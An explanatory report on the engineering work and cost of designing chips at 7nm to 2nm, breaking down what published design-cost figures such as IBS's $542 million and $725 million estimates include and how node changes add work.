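# The engineering effort and cost of designing leading-edge chips, from 7nm to 2nm

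## How a leading-edge chip is designed and what its design cost includes

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires between them. A large processor has tens of billions of transistors. IEEE's *IC Design* defines chip design as everything from the functional specification to the delivery of a finished layout to a factory. Most companies that design leading-edge chips own no factory and send the layout to a foundry, a company such as Taiwan's TSMC that manufactures other companies' designs.

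Foundries develop manufacturing technology in generations called process nodes, which they sell under names such as 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm. The names are labels rather than measurements, so no part of a 3nm chip has to be three nanometres wide. A newer node generally fits more transistors into the same area. Moving a design to another node takes substantial rework.

Few companies publish what it cost them to design a chip at these nodes, and estimates range from about $50 million to well over $1 billion. Some of that spread reflects real differences between chips, but much of it comes from differences in what each estimator counted, which are hard to see without knowing what the design work involves.

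### From specification to working silicon

Each step in designing a chip can take as much labour as a major software project, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) lists thirteen stages from planning to volume production. In practice the stages overlap, and a problem in a late stage often sends engineers back to an early one.

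Architects first decide what the chip is for, how fast it must be, and how much power and silicon area it may use. They divide it into blocks and simulate rough models of the alternatives to see, for example, whether a wider connection to memory is worth the area. They then pass on a specification and a first floorplan, with an area budget for each block.

Designers then write the blocks as register-transfer-level code (RTL), almost always in the SystemVerilog language. RTL describes which values move between registers, the small memories that hold them, on each cycle of the chip's clock, and what logic or arithmetic the circuit performs on the way. Many large chips are systems on chip (SoCs), which combine processors, memory controllers, interfaces and other functions. Wong and colleagues put the share of RTL written specifically for the chip at only 20 to 30 per cent in most modern SoCs.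 The rest comes as IP (intellectual property) blocks, ready-made circuit modules that the company reuses from an earlier chip or licenses from a vendor. Companies often buy a controller for PCIe, the standard link between a processor and the other cards in a server, because building one would need a team of its own.

Before manufacture, verification engineers check that the RTL behaves as the specification requires. This takes the largest share of the hardware effort. They build a software test environment that feeds the design millions of random but legal inputs and compares the outputs with those of a reference model. On selected blocks they also use formal tools, which prove that a property holds for every possible input. Formal proof does not scale to a whole chip, so most of the checking is still simulation, which cannot cover every possible input. Teams therefore track which lines of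 code, internal states and listed scenarios the tests have exercised, a measure called coverage. Reaching the last tenth of coverage can take weeks of writing tests by hand. Once the tests meet the coverage goals and no serious bug remains open, the team freezes the RTL.

Software engineers have to write the firmware and drivers while hardware engineers are still designing the chip. They test this code by emulation, which means running the unfinished design on special hardware. Wong and colleagues report that emulators run at about 50 MHz. That is far slower than a finished processor, but a thousand times faster than software simulation and fast enough to boot Linux.

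Physical design turns the RTL into a layout. A synthesis program translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. It chooses the gates from a library of small circuits that the foundry or a vendor has already drawn. Engineers assign a region of the chip to each block, and other programs place the gates and route the wires through ten to nineteen layers of metal. Much of the labour goes into timing. At 5 GHz a signal has 0.2 nanoseconds to get from one register to the next, and the slowest path on the chip limits the clock for all the others. When a path is too slow, engineers enlarge its gates, move them closer together, or ask the RTL designers to change the code.

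Leading-edge chips are too complex to design by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, a market dominated by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The software needs an exact description of what the foundry can make, which the foundry supplies as a process design kit (PDK), a package of rules, transistor models and files for one node. A company that wants to be early on a new node has to start with an unfinished kit. According to Wong and colleagues, real chip design usually starts with version 0.5, which draws on early test silicon. Production designs use version 1.0, and the foundry tightens its rules between the two versions, so early customers may have to redo work.

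Signoff is the final set of checks. Engineers test the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, confirm that the wires as drawn match the netlist, and make sure that every transistor gets enough voltage. They also recalculate the timing at each corner, a combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature at which the chip must still work. One corner might be slow transistors, a supply voltage 10 per cent below nominal and a temperature of 105°C.

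The designers then send the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out because the file used to travel on reels of magnetic tape. The foundry uses the layout to make a mask set, the patterned plates it needs to print the chip's layers. Every design needs its own mask set, which SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* compares to a group of stencils.

First silicon usually arrives eight to twelve weeks later. Engineers mount the chips on test boards, look for faults and work around what they can in firmware. Wong and colleagues write that the first version rarely goes into production and that most teams budget for a respin, a corrected version that needs new masks and wafers. If a fix only reroutes some wires, the foundry can keep many of the old masks. If the fault is deeper, the team has to go back through design and verification, and usually has to pay for a full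 new set of masks.

### What "design cost" can mean

What a company spends once per design, however many chips it goes on to make, is non-recurring engineering cost (NRE). Wafers, packaging and the testing of each unit are recurring costs. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on building custom chips out of smaller pieces of silicon, gives the relation between the two:

$$C_{\text{unit}} = C_{\text{RE}} + \frac{C_{\text{NRE}}}{V}$$

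Here $C_{\text{RE}}$ is the recurring cost of one chip and $V$ is the number of chips made. An NRE of $260 million adds $260 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million, and $5,200 if it makes 50,000.

Researchers who model chip costs disagree on what belongs in non-recurring engineering (NRE) cost. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) includes software. *ChipletPart* (2025) lists IP qualification, architecture simulation, verification, physical design and licence fees, but doesn't mention writing software. *CATCH* (2025) counts front-end design (roughly, the work before the RTL freeze), back-end design (roughly, the work after it) and masks. *Mozart* adopts the *CATCH* model but describes NRE as also covering validation hardware and software adaptation. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adds package design, and puts the software that connects the chips to a data centre under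 a separate heading.

A chip's estimated design cost depends heavily on what is included. A teaching example from the University of Cambridge calculates the cost of an older 45nm chip from ten hardware engineers for six months, twenty software engineers for a year and one mask set. The software engineers account for about half of the total.

Most of the confusion goes away if one keeps four scopes apart.

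The narrowest measure of design cost is the tape-out bill, which is what the foundry charges for the masks and the first wafers. It can be small when several customers share a mask set. *CATCH* models this sharing by charging each design for the fraction of the printing field it occupies.

Hardware NRE includes the tape-out bill, the engineers from architecture to signoff, their EDA tools, the IP licences and the computing. At the prices that Khazraee and colleagues collected in 2016, a licence for physical design software cost $20,000 a month, more than the engineer who used it. The amount of engineering depends on what is in the chip as well as on its size. *CATCH* treats memory as cheap to design, since a script can generate it, and analog circuits as the most labour-intensive, since they typically need custom layout.

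Product development costs include everything the company must pay for before it has a product to sell: hardware NRE, software, any respins, and the boards and fixtures for testing and qualification.

The widest scope is a company's whole chip programme, covering several products over several years. *The Real Numbers*, a trade-press article in Semiconductor Engineering, warns that people easily confuse the NRE of one chip with a company's internal cost of moving to a new node, which the company spreads over departments and many designs. A large firm may have no natural way to separate the two. *Optimal Scheduling and Allocation for IC Design Management* describes such firms as running several projects at once from a limited pool of engineers, servers and licences, so one chip's share of the pool is partly an accounting decision. Olofsson (2014), the founder of the chip company Adapteva, points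 out in *An Introduction to Semiconductor Economics* that tools a firm has already paid for may add nothing to the cost of its next chip.

### One invented chip, four figures

Suppose a company spends three years designing a 3nm accelerator for AI. An accelerator is a chip specialised for one kind of computation. The hardware work takes 500 person-years, at $300,000 for each year of one engineer's work. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) reports that companies of this kind spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on tools, IP and verification; the example uses $100,000. The primer puts an advanced mask set at $40 million and a leading-edge respin at $50 million to $100 million; the example assumes one respin at $60 million. The remaining amounts are made up.

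| Scope | What it adds to the row above | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out bill | Mask set, $40M; first wafers, $5M | $45M |
| Hardware NRE | 500 person-years of hardware engineering, $150M; tools and IP, $50M; servers and cloud computing, $15M | $260M |
| Product development | 300 person-years of software, $90M; one respin, $60M; test boards and qualification, $20M | $430M |
| Chip programme | A cheaper variant, $150M; a successor, $400M; teams and test chips that serve all three products, $220M | $1,200M |

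The largest of these figures is about 27 times the smallest, yet a journalist could report any of them as the cost of the accelerator and have a source inside the company to support it.

Even the cost in a single row can differ for the same chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?*, Frank Schirrmeister of the IP company Arteris asks how much of the RTL behind published totals was new, and whether the company had to buy an emulator. If the invented company already had usable IP blocks and servers from an earlier product, its extra spending on this one could be tens of millions of dollars below $260 million, while a start-up with the same design would have to pay the full amount.

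### From dollars to person-years

Dollars are a poor measure of engineering effort because they combine labour with masks and licences. Dividing the labour cost by a fully loaded annual salary converts it into person-years. That salary should include pay, benefits and overheads, but not design tools, which are budgeted separately.

The median wage for computer hardware engineers in US semiconductor and component manufacturing was $162,460 in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Hardware Engineers*. Benefits make up 30 per cent of private employers' labour costs, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). If that average holds for chip designers, the wage is 70 per cent of the full cost, which is then about $232,000. Khazraee and colleagues instead add 65 per cent to salary for benefits and supplies, which would give $268,000. Neither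 calculation allows for stock grants, a large part of pay at the big chip firms, or for pay rises since 2024. A round $300,000 seems reasonable for a leading-edge team in the United States. At that rate, $100 million of labour is about 333 person-years. At $200,000, which may be more accurate for a team in a cheaper country, it is 500.

Dividing a cost by an engineer's salary gives person-years only if the cost is all labour. Dividing the invented chip's whole hardware NRE of $260 million by $300,000 gives about 870 person-years, but its engineers worked 500, because the total also includes masks, wafers, licences and servers. If a published total has no breakdown, the reader has to guess the labour share first, and that guess may well introduce more error than the assumed salary does.

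Some companies disclose headcount instead of money. Multiplying a growing team's final size by the length of the project overstates the effort, often badly, because it counts engineers who joined late as if they had worked from the start. Suppose the invented company had 300 hardware engineers at tape-out, after three years of work. Multiplying gives 900 person-years, but if the team averaged 60 engineers in the first year, 180 in the second and 260 in the third, the actual effort was 500 person-years.

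What one wants is the average headcount times the duration. If a team grows steadily from $H_0$ to $H_1$ people over $T$ years, the effort is

$$E = \frac{H_0 + H_1}{2}\,T$$

so a team that grew steadily from almost nothing did about half of what its final size suggests. The same multiplication overcounts when some of the engineers also worked on other chips. Headcount can err in the other direction too. Contractors are usually missing from it, and so are the engineers of a design partner, a company such as Broadcom that does part of the design, usually the physical part, for a customer.

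## The IBS estimates: $542 million at 5nm, $725 million at 2nm

The design costs that appear most often in news stories, consultants' reports and policy papers come from one consultancy, International Business Strategies (IBS). Its two best-known figures are $542 million for a 5nm chip and $725 million for a 2nm chip. Both are totals for an unnamed chip, so the reader has to work out which costs IBS included and what kind of chip it assumed.

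### What IBS counts

Handel Jones founded, owns and runs IBS. SEMI's *Handel Jones*, a biography on the chip trade association's website, lists chip designers, manufacturers and foundries among the firm's customers, and the cost of complex designs on new nodes among its subjects. IBS sells custom studies and works on retainer, according to MapQuest's *International Business Strategies, Inc*, a directory entry that draws on the firm's own site. IBS therefore probably sees some real budgets. But it is also paid to advise executives on decisions that look harder when design costs rise steeply. This is a reason to treat its estimates with some caution, though it isn't evidence that IBS inflates them.

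Little of IBS's method is public. Outsiders usually see the figures as a bar chart with one bar per node. *Semiconductor design and manufacturing* (Bauer, Burkacky and colleagues, 2020), an article from the consultancy McKinsey, reproduces IBS's series with a footnote on what it includes: IP qualification, architecture, verification, physical design, software, prototyping, and validation, which here means testing the first silicon. *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (Palma, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2022), a report by Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association, gives the same list in a footnote. An IBS total is therefore closer to a product development cost than to hardware NRE. Neither footnote mentions respins or masks, though masks may well fall under prototyping.

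IBS seems to share the detailed figures behind its bar chart only with clients. Frank Schirrmeister of Arteris told Semiconductor Engineering that he once had four or five sets of IBS data but could not publish the numbers, so he averaged the spending categories and drew his own chart.

There are only hints about the kind of chip the estimates assume. The Korean newspaper ETNews reported in March 2022 that IBS's survey reflects the maximum cost of a design and that actual spending may differ. Semiconductor Engineering describes early industry estimates in general as extrapolations, mostly from a shared industry roadmap that ended in 2016. It adds that many forecasters assumed every new chip would fill a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

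Shilov writes in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* that the 2nm figure applies to a fairly large chip that a company with no IP of its own develops from scratch. Morphy, in *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*, attributes much the same description to IBS itself. Shilov gives no source for this caveat, so it's unclear whether IBS ever said this or whether a journalist's reasonable inference was later attributed to IBS.

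### The estimates by node and year

IBS has revised its figures several times. The table below lists them in millions of dollars, by the date each set became public. The first two columns come from IBS charts of 2014 and 2018 that Semiconductor Engineering compares in *What Will That Chip Cost?* Semiconductor Engineering's 2018 article *Big Trouble At 3nm* gives the exact 7nm and 5nm figures and a range for 3nm, and Palma and colleagues give the figures for older nodes. The 2020 figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond*, and the March 2022 figures come from ETNews.

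The last IBS column combines two sources. By December 2022, executives of the chip company Marvell had shown financial analysts a slide of design costs from 28nm to 2nm. VBsemi's *Cost Allocation in Semiconductor Chip Production* (2022), a page from a component vendor, reports the slide's numbers without saying where Marvell got them. IBS is very likely the source of those numbers, because the slide's 2nm figure is $724 million, only $1 million below the IBS figure that Shilov reported in August 2023.

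| Node | IBS 2014 | IBS 2018 | IBS 2020 | IBS March 2022 | IBS late 2022 to 2023 | Gartner 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65nm | – | 29 | – | – | – | – |
| 40nm | – | 38 | – | – | – | – |
| 28nm | 85 | 51 | – | 40 | 43 | 30 |
| 22nm | – | 70 | – | – | – | – |
| 16/14nm | 310 | 106 | – | – | – | 80 |
| 10nm | – | 174 | – | – | – | 120, or 192 with software |
| 7nm | – | 298 | 222 | 217 | 249 | 271 |
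| 5nm | – | 542 | 436 | 416 | 449 | – |
| 3nm | – | 500–1,500 | 650 | 590 | 581 | – |
| 2nm | – | – | – | – | 725 | – |

The top of the 2018 range for 3nm, $1.5 billion, was for a complex Nvidia graphics processor. IBS seems to have published no estimate of design cost since the $725 million one. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip-design research, still cites Shilov's 2023 article.

Gartner, a much larger research firm, produced the only comparable series of estimates, which Semiconductor Engineering's *10nm Versus 7nm* reported in 2016. The best-known figure in the series is $271 million for a 7nm SoC. Gartner also estimated the engineering effort, which IBS's public charts omit: about 500 engineer-years for a mid-range SoC at 7nm, 300 at 10nm, 200 at 14nm and 100 at 28nm.

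Gartner's 7nm estimate of $271 million for 500 engineer-years works out to $542,000 per engineer-year. If an engineer-year costs $300,000, labour would account for $150 million of the total. The other $121 million would have to cover tools, IP, masks and computing, or software engineers whose work Gartner left out of the 500 engineer-years. Gartner's 28nm figures work out to only $300,000 per engineer-year. Either non-labour costs grew much faster than the teams did, or Gartner counted different things at the two nodes.

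There is some reason to suspect the second. For 10nm Gartner gave $120 million and said embedded software would add 60 per cent, for a total of $192 million. If its 28nm and 14nm figures also leave out software, the same addition raises them to $48 million and $128 million. In 2018 IBS estimated $51 million and $106 million for those nodes, $174 million for 10nm and $298 million for 7nm. If so, the two firms' estimates agree to within about a fifth from 28nm to 7nm. This is only mildly reassuring, because both firms talk to the same chip companies and may well share their assumptions.

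### How the figures spread

People often cite outdated IBS figures. Bauer and colleagues gave $540 million for 5nm in August 2020, some months after IBS had lowered its estimate to $436 million. Palma and colleagues still used $542 million in November 2022, after IBS had lowered the figure twice. Their claim that the cost of designing a chip on the newest node rose more than 18-fold between 2006 and 2020 depends on the older figure. They argue for $20 billion to $30 billion of public investment in American chip design and research by 2030, much of it as a tax incentive for the companies that the trade association represents.

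In June 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which was behind that report, showed the same series on a slide and added that a 3nm chip costs over $1 billion to design. By then, IBS's own figure for 3nm was below $600 million. The $1 billion figure probably comes from the upper part of IBS's 2018 range.

The 18-fold rise has another problem. Palma and colleagues label each bar with the year in which the node entered production, so $106 million looks like the cost of a 16nm chip in 2014. But IBS's estimate in 2014 was about $310 million. The $106 million is what IBS thought in 2018, when engineers had four years of experience with the node. The same chart puts 5nm at $542 million two years before anyone had it in volume production. Setting well-understood nodes beside a brand-new one makes the curve steeper than it would have looked to the first customers on each node. If one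 compares only the estimates that IBS made around the time each node was new, the cost rose from $310 million at 16/14nm in 2014 to $436 million at 5nm in 2020. That is an increase of about 40 per cent, where the 2018 chart shows a fivefold one. (The comparison assumes that the $310 million was a fair estimate at the time, and there are good reasons to doubt that.)

Marvell had its own reason to show analysts steeply rising design costs. It designs custom chips for other companies, and its services become more attractive as it costs customers more to design chips alone.

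By 2025, the $725 million figure was circulating without IBS's name. The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times attributed it to sources in the supply chain. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) relayed it as the cost of developing a single 2nm chip from the start of the project to final output, while TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) cited the same newspaper report but described the figure as the cost of bringing the whole 2nm manufacturing process from research to mass production. TechNode's version is inconsistent with IBS's estimates, because in 2018 Jones told Semiconductor Engineering that developing a 3nm process would cost $4 billion to $5 billion. The newspaper report isn't independent confirmation of IBS's estimate, since the number is exactly the same and the sources may have been repeating it.

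### Inside the $725 million

Shilov attributes about $314 million (43 per cent) of the 2nm figure to software and about $154 million (21 per cent) to verification. The remaining amount, about $257 million (35 per cent), would cover architecture, physical design, IP qualification, prototyping and validation if IBS kept the categories it used in 2018.

Without software the same chip would cost $411 million, and that is the number to set beside a company's figure for hardware alone.

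The split also gives a rough idea of the staffing. Software costs are nearly all labour, so at $300,000 a year per engineer, the $314 million pays for about 1,050 person-years. The verification budget would pay for at most 510, and in practice fewer, because it also covers servers, licences and perhaps emulators. The remaining $257 million has to cover the architects, the physical design engineers, the licensed IP and the prototypes. If the prototypes include a mask set at about $40 million, a little over $200 million is left for the architects, engineers and IP.

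It is hard to say how much of that goes to IP. ETNews wrote in 2022 that software and IP together make up half of the initial cost of a design, and going by Shilov's figures, software alone accounts for most of that half. In older IBS numbers, published in a 2014 Design & Reuse post about the customers of Kilopass, a memory IP vendor, IP accounts for just over $1 million of a typical $18 million design in 2004, and more than a quarter of a typical design of nearly $50 million ten years later. As a vendor, Kilopass had an obvious interest in showing that chip designers were buying more IP. IBS's chart for 2014 had about $310 million for a 16/14nm chip, six times its figure for a typical design, so the headline numbers never described ordinary chips.

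### Why IBS lowered its own figures

Between its 2014 and 2018 charts, IBS cut its 16/14nm estimate by two-thirds, from about $310 million to $106 million, and its 28nm estimate by 40 per cent, from about $85 million to $51 million. Semiconductor Engineering, which compared the two charts, leaves open whether the early estimates were too high or whether designing on a node gets that much cheaper as the node matures. It then applies a similar discount to the 2018 figures, which gives about $280 million for 5nm and $160 million for 7nm.

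The decline may be real, because designing on a node gets easier after the first designs. Marc Swinnen of Ansys, which sells simulation and signoff software, told the magazine that early customers solve many problems by brute force, using whatever tools exist and enough people to make them work. The EDA vendors learn from those customers and automate the steps, so later customers need fewer people. Isadore Katz of Siemens, which also sells EDA software, similarly said that engineers did not understand the electrical side effects of low supply voltages when they started on 14nm, but now have standard ways of handling them.

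The 28nm estimates fit this account quite well. Foundries introduced the node in 2011, so by 2014 IBS could use finished chips instead of forecasting. Its estimate still fell from about $85 million in 2014 to $51 million in 2018 and about $40 million in 2022. One would expect this long, slowing decline for a node in everyday use if engineers and tools were getting better at it.

For 16/14nm I would expect the same process to have produced a similar decline, and it is nowhere near enough.

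IBS cut its 16/14nm estimate by two-thirds in four years. Its 7nm estimate fell by only 27 per cent in the four years after that node entered production, from $298 million to $217 million, or by 16 per cent if the later figure is the $249 million on Marvell's slide. Gartner also estimated a much lower cost for 14nm in 2016, $80 million, or perhaps $128 million with software, only two years after IBS's estimate of $310 million. Most of the drop in IBS's 16/14nm estimate was probably the correction of a forecasting error. IBS had little experience to extrapolate from, because the foundries' 16/14nm processes were their first with finFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon as a fin.

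The estimates for the newer nodes had smaller errors of the same kind. IBS cut its 5nm estimate from $542 million to $436 million by the spring of 2020, when foundries were only beginning to ramp up production. It cut its 3nm estimate from $650 million to $590 million before any foundry was making 3nm chips in volume. Both cuts came too early to be explained by designers gaining experience with these nodes.

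Both explanations therefore hold, in proportions that vary by node, and the discount that Semiconductor Engineering applied looks too large. It is based on the 16/14nm revision, which was exceptional, and IBS's later estimates for 5nm, between $416 million and $449 million, are far above the discounted $280 million. The magazine also calls 2018 the last time anyone made such an estimate, although it printed lower ones from IBS in 2020.

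The most recent change was an increase of about $32 million each for 7nm and 5nm, from the figures ETNews reported to those on Marvell's slide some months later. Rising wages might explain the increase, or the slide may use a different edition of IBS's data. Either way, a difference of 10 or 15 per cent between two IBS figures probably means very little.

These comparisons are all between IBS's own estimates, so they test how stable the estimates are but provide little evidence of whether they are right. Another IBS estimate, that one of Apple's 3nm phone chips costs about $50 to make, is easier to check against an outside source. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calculated a cost of about $40, assuming a chip of 105 square millimetres, 586 chips per wafer and a yield of 85 per cent. IBS did not state the chip's size, so the comparison is rough,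 but its figure was again on the high side.

### Chips made from scratch

The most common objection to the IBS figures is that nobody designs a whole chip from scratch. Steve Carlson of Cadence made this argument in 2014, in Semiconductor Engineering's *How Much Will That Chip Cost?* He said that developing a product from scratch can be hugely expensive, but that most companies reuse IP, software and infrastructure, and that Cadence had seen costs come down to $20 million. The article put real costs at $20 million to $50 million for companies with plenty of reusable IP, against projections of up to $300 million. Cadence sells EDA tools and IP, so it gains customers if more companies believe they can afford an advanced chip.

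Katz makes the same objection about large companies. He told Semiconductor Engineering that Qualcomm or Nvidia would carry an existing architecture over to 5nm, improve it on the way, and develop a family of parts from it rather than build a single chip. Brian Jeff of Arm, which licenses processor designs, says one partner saved 80 engineering-years on a high-end infrastructure SoC by using IP that Arm had already integrated and checked. At $300,000 per engineering-year, that is $24 million before Arm's fee. This is under 5 per cent of $542 million, so a company would need many such savings to bring the total down to Carlson's range.

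The breakdown of the 2nm figure gives a rough idea of how much reuse could save. If a company already had all the software it needed and had to do only half of the remaining work, its 2nm chip would still cost about $206 million to design. In the same proportions, IBS's $217 million for 7nm would fall to about $62 million. That is within the $50 million to $75 million that SemiAnalysis reports for 7nm start-ups it has worked with, although their totals include software. SemiAnalysis, which has start-ups among its clients, calls the chart in McKinsey's article simply incorrect. A more charitable explanation is that the start-ups designed smaller and simpler chips than the one IBS priced, and bought much of what they did not design.

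As with the invented accelerator, a company saves most when it already owns usable IP from an earlier chip. The objection is therefore stronger when applied to the extra cost of one more chip at an established company than to the cost of entering the business.

Swinnen attributes the big headline numbers to companies such as Apple that go first on a new process, with hundreds of designers, new licences and a new mask set, and says costs are much lower on an older node. Katz suspects the published totals also include work that is not specific to any one chip, such as characterising the new transistors and building the models that predict how wires behave. Foundries, EDA vendors and the first few customers share that work, and later customers get most of it ready-made. Both men work for companies with a commercial interest in selling tools to those later customers.

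Semiconductor Engineering points out that many AI chips consist of one small arithmetic unit repeated thousands of times. Engineers design and verify the unit once, so such a chip can fill a reticle and still take far less effort than a phone processor with dozens of different blocks. An estimate that rises with area or transistor count will be too high for these accelerators. Shilov adds that IBS assumed traditional design methods for its 2nm estimate, without the AI-based EDA tools already on the market in 2023.

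At $542 million, a 5nm chip would be too expensive for nearly all start-ups, but not for the largest firms. Palma and colleagues estimate that US companies spent $40 billion on design research and development in 2021, enough to pay for more than 70 chips at that price. A popular argument against the IBS figures, that too few companies could pay so much, therefore fails. Semiconductor Engineering argues that only two or three 5nm chips would exist if each really cost $542 million, and Katz likewise doubts that more than a handful of companies could pay for one.

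Semiconductor Engineering reports most of these objections but still concludes that the published numbers are in the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs, and it warns against counting only the costs up to tape-out. Carlson similarly said in 2014 that the top-line figures vary from company to company but the curve has the same shape for most of them. Estimates for older nodes also provide some support. John Koeter of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering in the same year that designing a new chip from scratch at 65nm to 40nm cost roughly $40 million to $50 million. IBS's 2018 chart has lower figures, $29 million at 65nm and $38 million at 40nm, though Synopsys sells IP and benefits when designing from scratch looks expensive.

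The defence applies only to a large, varied chip that is the company's first on a new node and still needs most of its software written. Several hundred million dollars is a believable cost for such a chip at 5nm or below. For a second chip on the same node, or a regular accelerator built largely from licensed IP, the IBS figure is closer to a ceiling, as ETNews also described it. Some companies spend more. Shilov notes that large firms such as Nvidia put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars into a new platform, but that money pays for an architecture and a whole line of chips.

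## What moving to 7nm, 5nm, 3nm and 2nm adds to the work

IBS's cost estimates rise with every node, but companies usually also design bigger chips when they move to a newer node. Measuring how much the node itself adds to the cost requires comparing the same design on different nodes.

Companies do sometimes move a chip almost unchanged. Sony and IBM took the PlayStation 3's Cell processor from 90nm to 65nm and then 45nm, and Nvidia moved its Tegra X1 from 20nm to 16nm. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, list such ports and model the engineering time they take. For a chip on a single node, they calculate the hours from synthesis to signoff as

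$$T = N_{\text{unique}} \times E_{\text{node}}$$

where $E_{\text{node}}$ is the effort per transistor on that node. $N_{\text{unique}}$ counts only the transistors that engineers still have to lay out and check, so further copies of a finished block add nothing.

One example from Ning and colleagues resembles the compute chip in AMD's Zen 2 processors. It has 3.8 billion transistors, but only 475 million are unique, because its eight cores are copies of one design. In the model, this work takes 3.6 weeks at 14nm and 10.4 weeks at 7nm, nearly three times as long for the same circuit. Ning and colleagues warn that nobody outside the industry can check the absolute values. The ratio isn't independent evidence either, because they fitted the effort per transistor partly to published cost figures for each node.

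The formula is still useful because it separates the effect of a newer node, which raises the effort per transistor, from the effect of adding functions, which raises the number of unique transistors. The eight-core chip keeps the number of unique transistors fixed, so it is a good example for showing how newer nodes change the effort.

### More rules and more corners

A design rule limits the shapes in a layout, for example by setting the smallest gap between two wires. At 3nm a layout has to satisfy more than 25,000 rules, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. Wong and colleagues report that the design-rule manuals run to over 1,000 pages. Many of the rules exist because the finest features are too small to print in one exposure, so the foundry splits a layer over several masks, and each mask has its own spacing limits.

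The designers of the cell library meet the new rules first. *AutoDRI* (2026), a paper on software that draws cells automatically, gives an example of how the rules change. The researchers generated the same 41 cells under two sets of rules. In the simpler set, the rules for the lowest wiring layer specify distances between pieces of metal. In the second set, which imitates a commercial process below 7nm, they specify distances between cuts in the metal, and these distances also depend on the mask that makes each cut. The software could draw the cells under the second set only after the researchers added variables for cuts and masks.

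Most chip companies get their cells ready-made, but they still have to rebuild everything that uses them. Wong and colleagues say that changing the cell library causes more rework than any other step in porting a design. With new cells, the synthesis program picks different gates for the eight-core chip, so the old placement, wiring and timing results no longer apply. Physical design engineers rerun the whole flow and correct the violations that the tools can't fix.

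Signoff engineers also have more corners to check. Kundojjala and colleagues put the number at 5 to 7 for a 28nm chip and 20 to 30 or more at 3nm. The number grows quickly because each corner combines several sources of variation. Three transistor speeds, two voltages, two temperatures and two assumptions about wire resistance make 24 corners.

Computers do the extra calculations, but engineers have to find fixes that work at every corner. A signal must reach the next register in time when the transistors are slow. When they are fast, it must not arrive so early that it disturbs the value the register is still storing. Adding a small delay to a signal that arrives too early can make it arrive too late when the transistors are slow.

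Kundojjala and colleagues also report that verifying a 7nm chip takes 10 to 50 times as much computing as verifying a 28nm chip with the same number of gates. Simulating the same RTL takes the same computing on any node, so if the comparison is right, the increase must come from checks that use the gates, the layout or the timing. Most of the added cost is for servers and licences, and the number of engineers grows by far less.

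### Wires, voltage and new transistors

The delay along a wire of length $L$ is roughly

$$t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,r\,c\,L^2$$

where $r$ and $c$ are its resistance and capacitance per unit length. Suppose a new node shrinks every dimension of the eight-core chip by 30 per cent. $L^2$ falls by half, but so does the cross-section of the wire, which doubles $r$, while $c$ hardly changes. The signal therefore takes as long as before, although the transistors at either end have become faster.

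In practice the wire gets slower. Martins and Kobylinska explain in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* that copper needs a barrier around it, which takes up a larger share of a thinner wire, and that electrons scatter more at the wire's surfaces. Physical design engineers add amplifying gates along the wire or move it to a thicker layer higher up. If that isn't enough, the RTL designers have to spread the path over two clock cycles, and the verification engineers have to test the block again. A change of node can therefore create work for the front-end teams even when the chip's functions stay the same.

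Supplying power gets harder too. At 7nm the eight-core chip covers 74 square millimetres, compared with about 206 at 14nm. Unless its power consumption falls just as much, more current has to reach each square millimetre through thinner wires, and some of the voltage is lost on the way. With a supply of 0.75 volts and a tolerance of 10 per cent, the chip can lose only 75 millivolts before its cells switch too late. Engineers can widen the power wires, but that leaves less room for the signal wires.

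At 3nm, TSMC introduced FinFlex, which lets designers mix cells of different heights. Tall cells are fast, while short ones are small and use less power. Wong and colleagues report that Apple uses taller cells for its fastest processor cores and short ones for the rest of the chip. TSMC has a similar option at 2nm. Martins and Kobylinska point out that the floorplan team has to assign the cell types when it divides up the chip, and its choice affects the power grid, the position of the memories and the later timing checks. The team may therefore not discover a bad choice until it is expensive to change.

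At 2nm, the transistor changes from a finFET to a nanosheet design, in which the gate surrounds a stack of thin sheets. A cell designer can choose only the number of fins in a finFET, whereas the foundry offers several sheet widths for nanosheets. AnandTech's *TSMC* reported the foundry's warning that 2nm customers would need new design, simulation and verification software as well as new IP. An engineer who works with finished cells sees the new transistor mainly as another library with different timing.

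Analog designers have more to do because they size transistors individually. *ReLay* (2026), a paper on moving analog layouts between processes, describes software that transferred 77 circuits, which were simulated before and after. Transferring the layout changed the results by a median of 3.9 per cent, and changing the process altered them nearly ten times as much. Software can thus do much of the redrawing, but a designer still has to adjust the circuits that no longer meet their targets.

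Some processes deliver power from the back of the wafer, which frees wiring space on the front and lowers the voltage drop. Intel's 18A process already does this. TSMC planned to introduce it with its A16 process at the end of 2026, but its 2nm processes, N2 and N2P, still deliver power from the front, so the eight-core chip at TSMC's 2nm would not benefit. Backside power also adds work because the foundry has to thin the silicon, which makes heat spread less well. The research institute IMEC simulated a server processor and found spots up to 14°C hotter than with power from the front. Because heat, voltage and timing affect one another, engineers have to check them together from an early stage.

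### Starting before the rules are final

All this gets harder for a team that starts before the PDK is finished. The foundry gives versions 0.1 and 0.3, which are based entirely on simulated transistors, only to its closest partners. Version 0.5 still lacks some of the corners, which version 0.9 adds. The foundry may also use smaller updates between versions to forbid layout patterns that have failed in test wafers.

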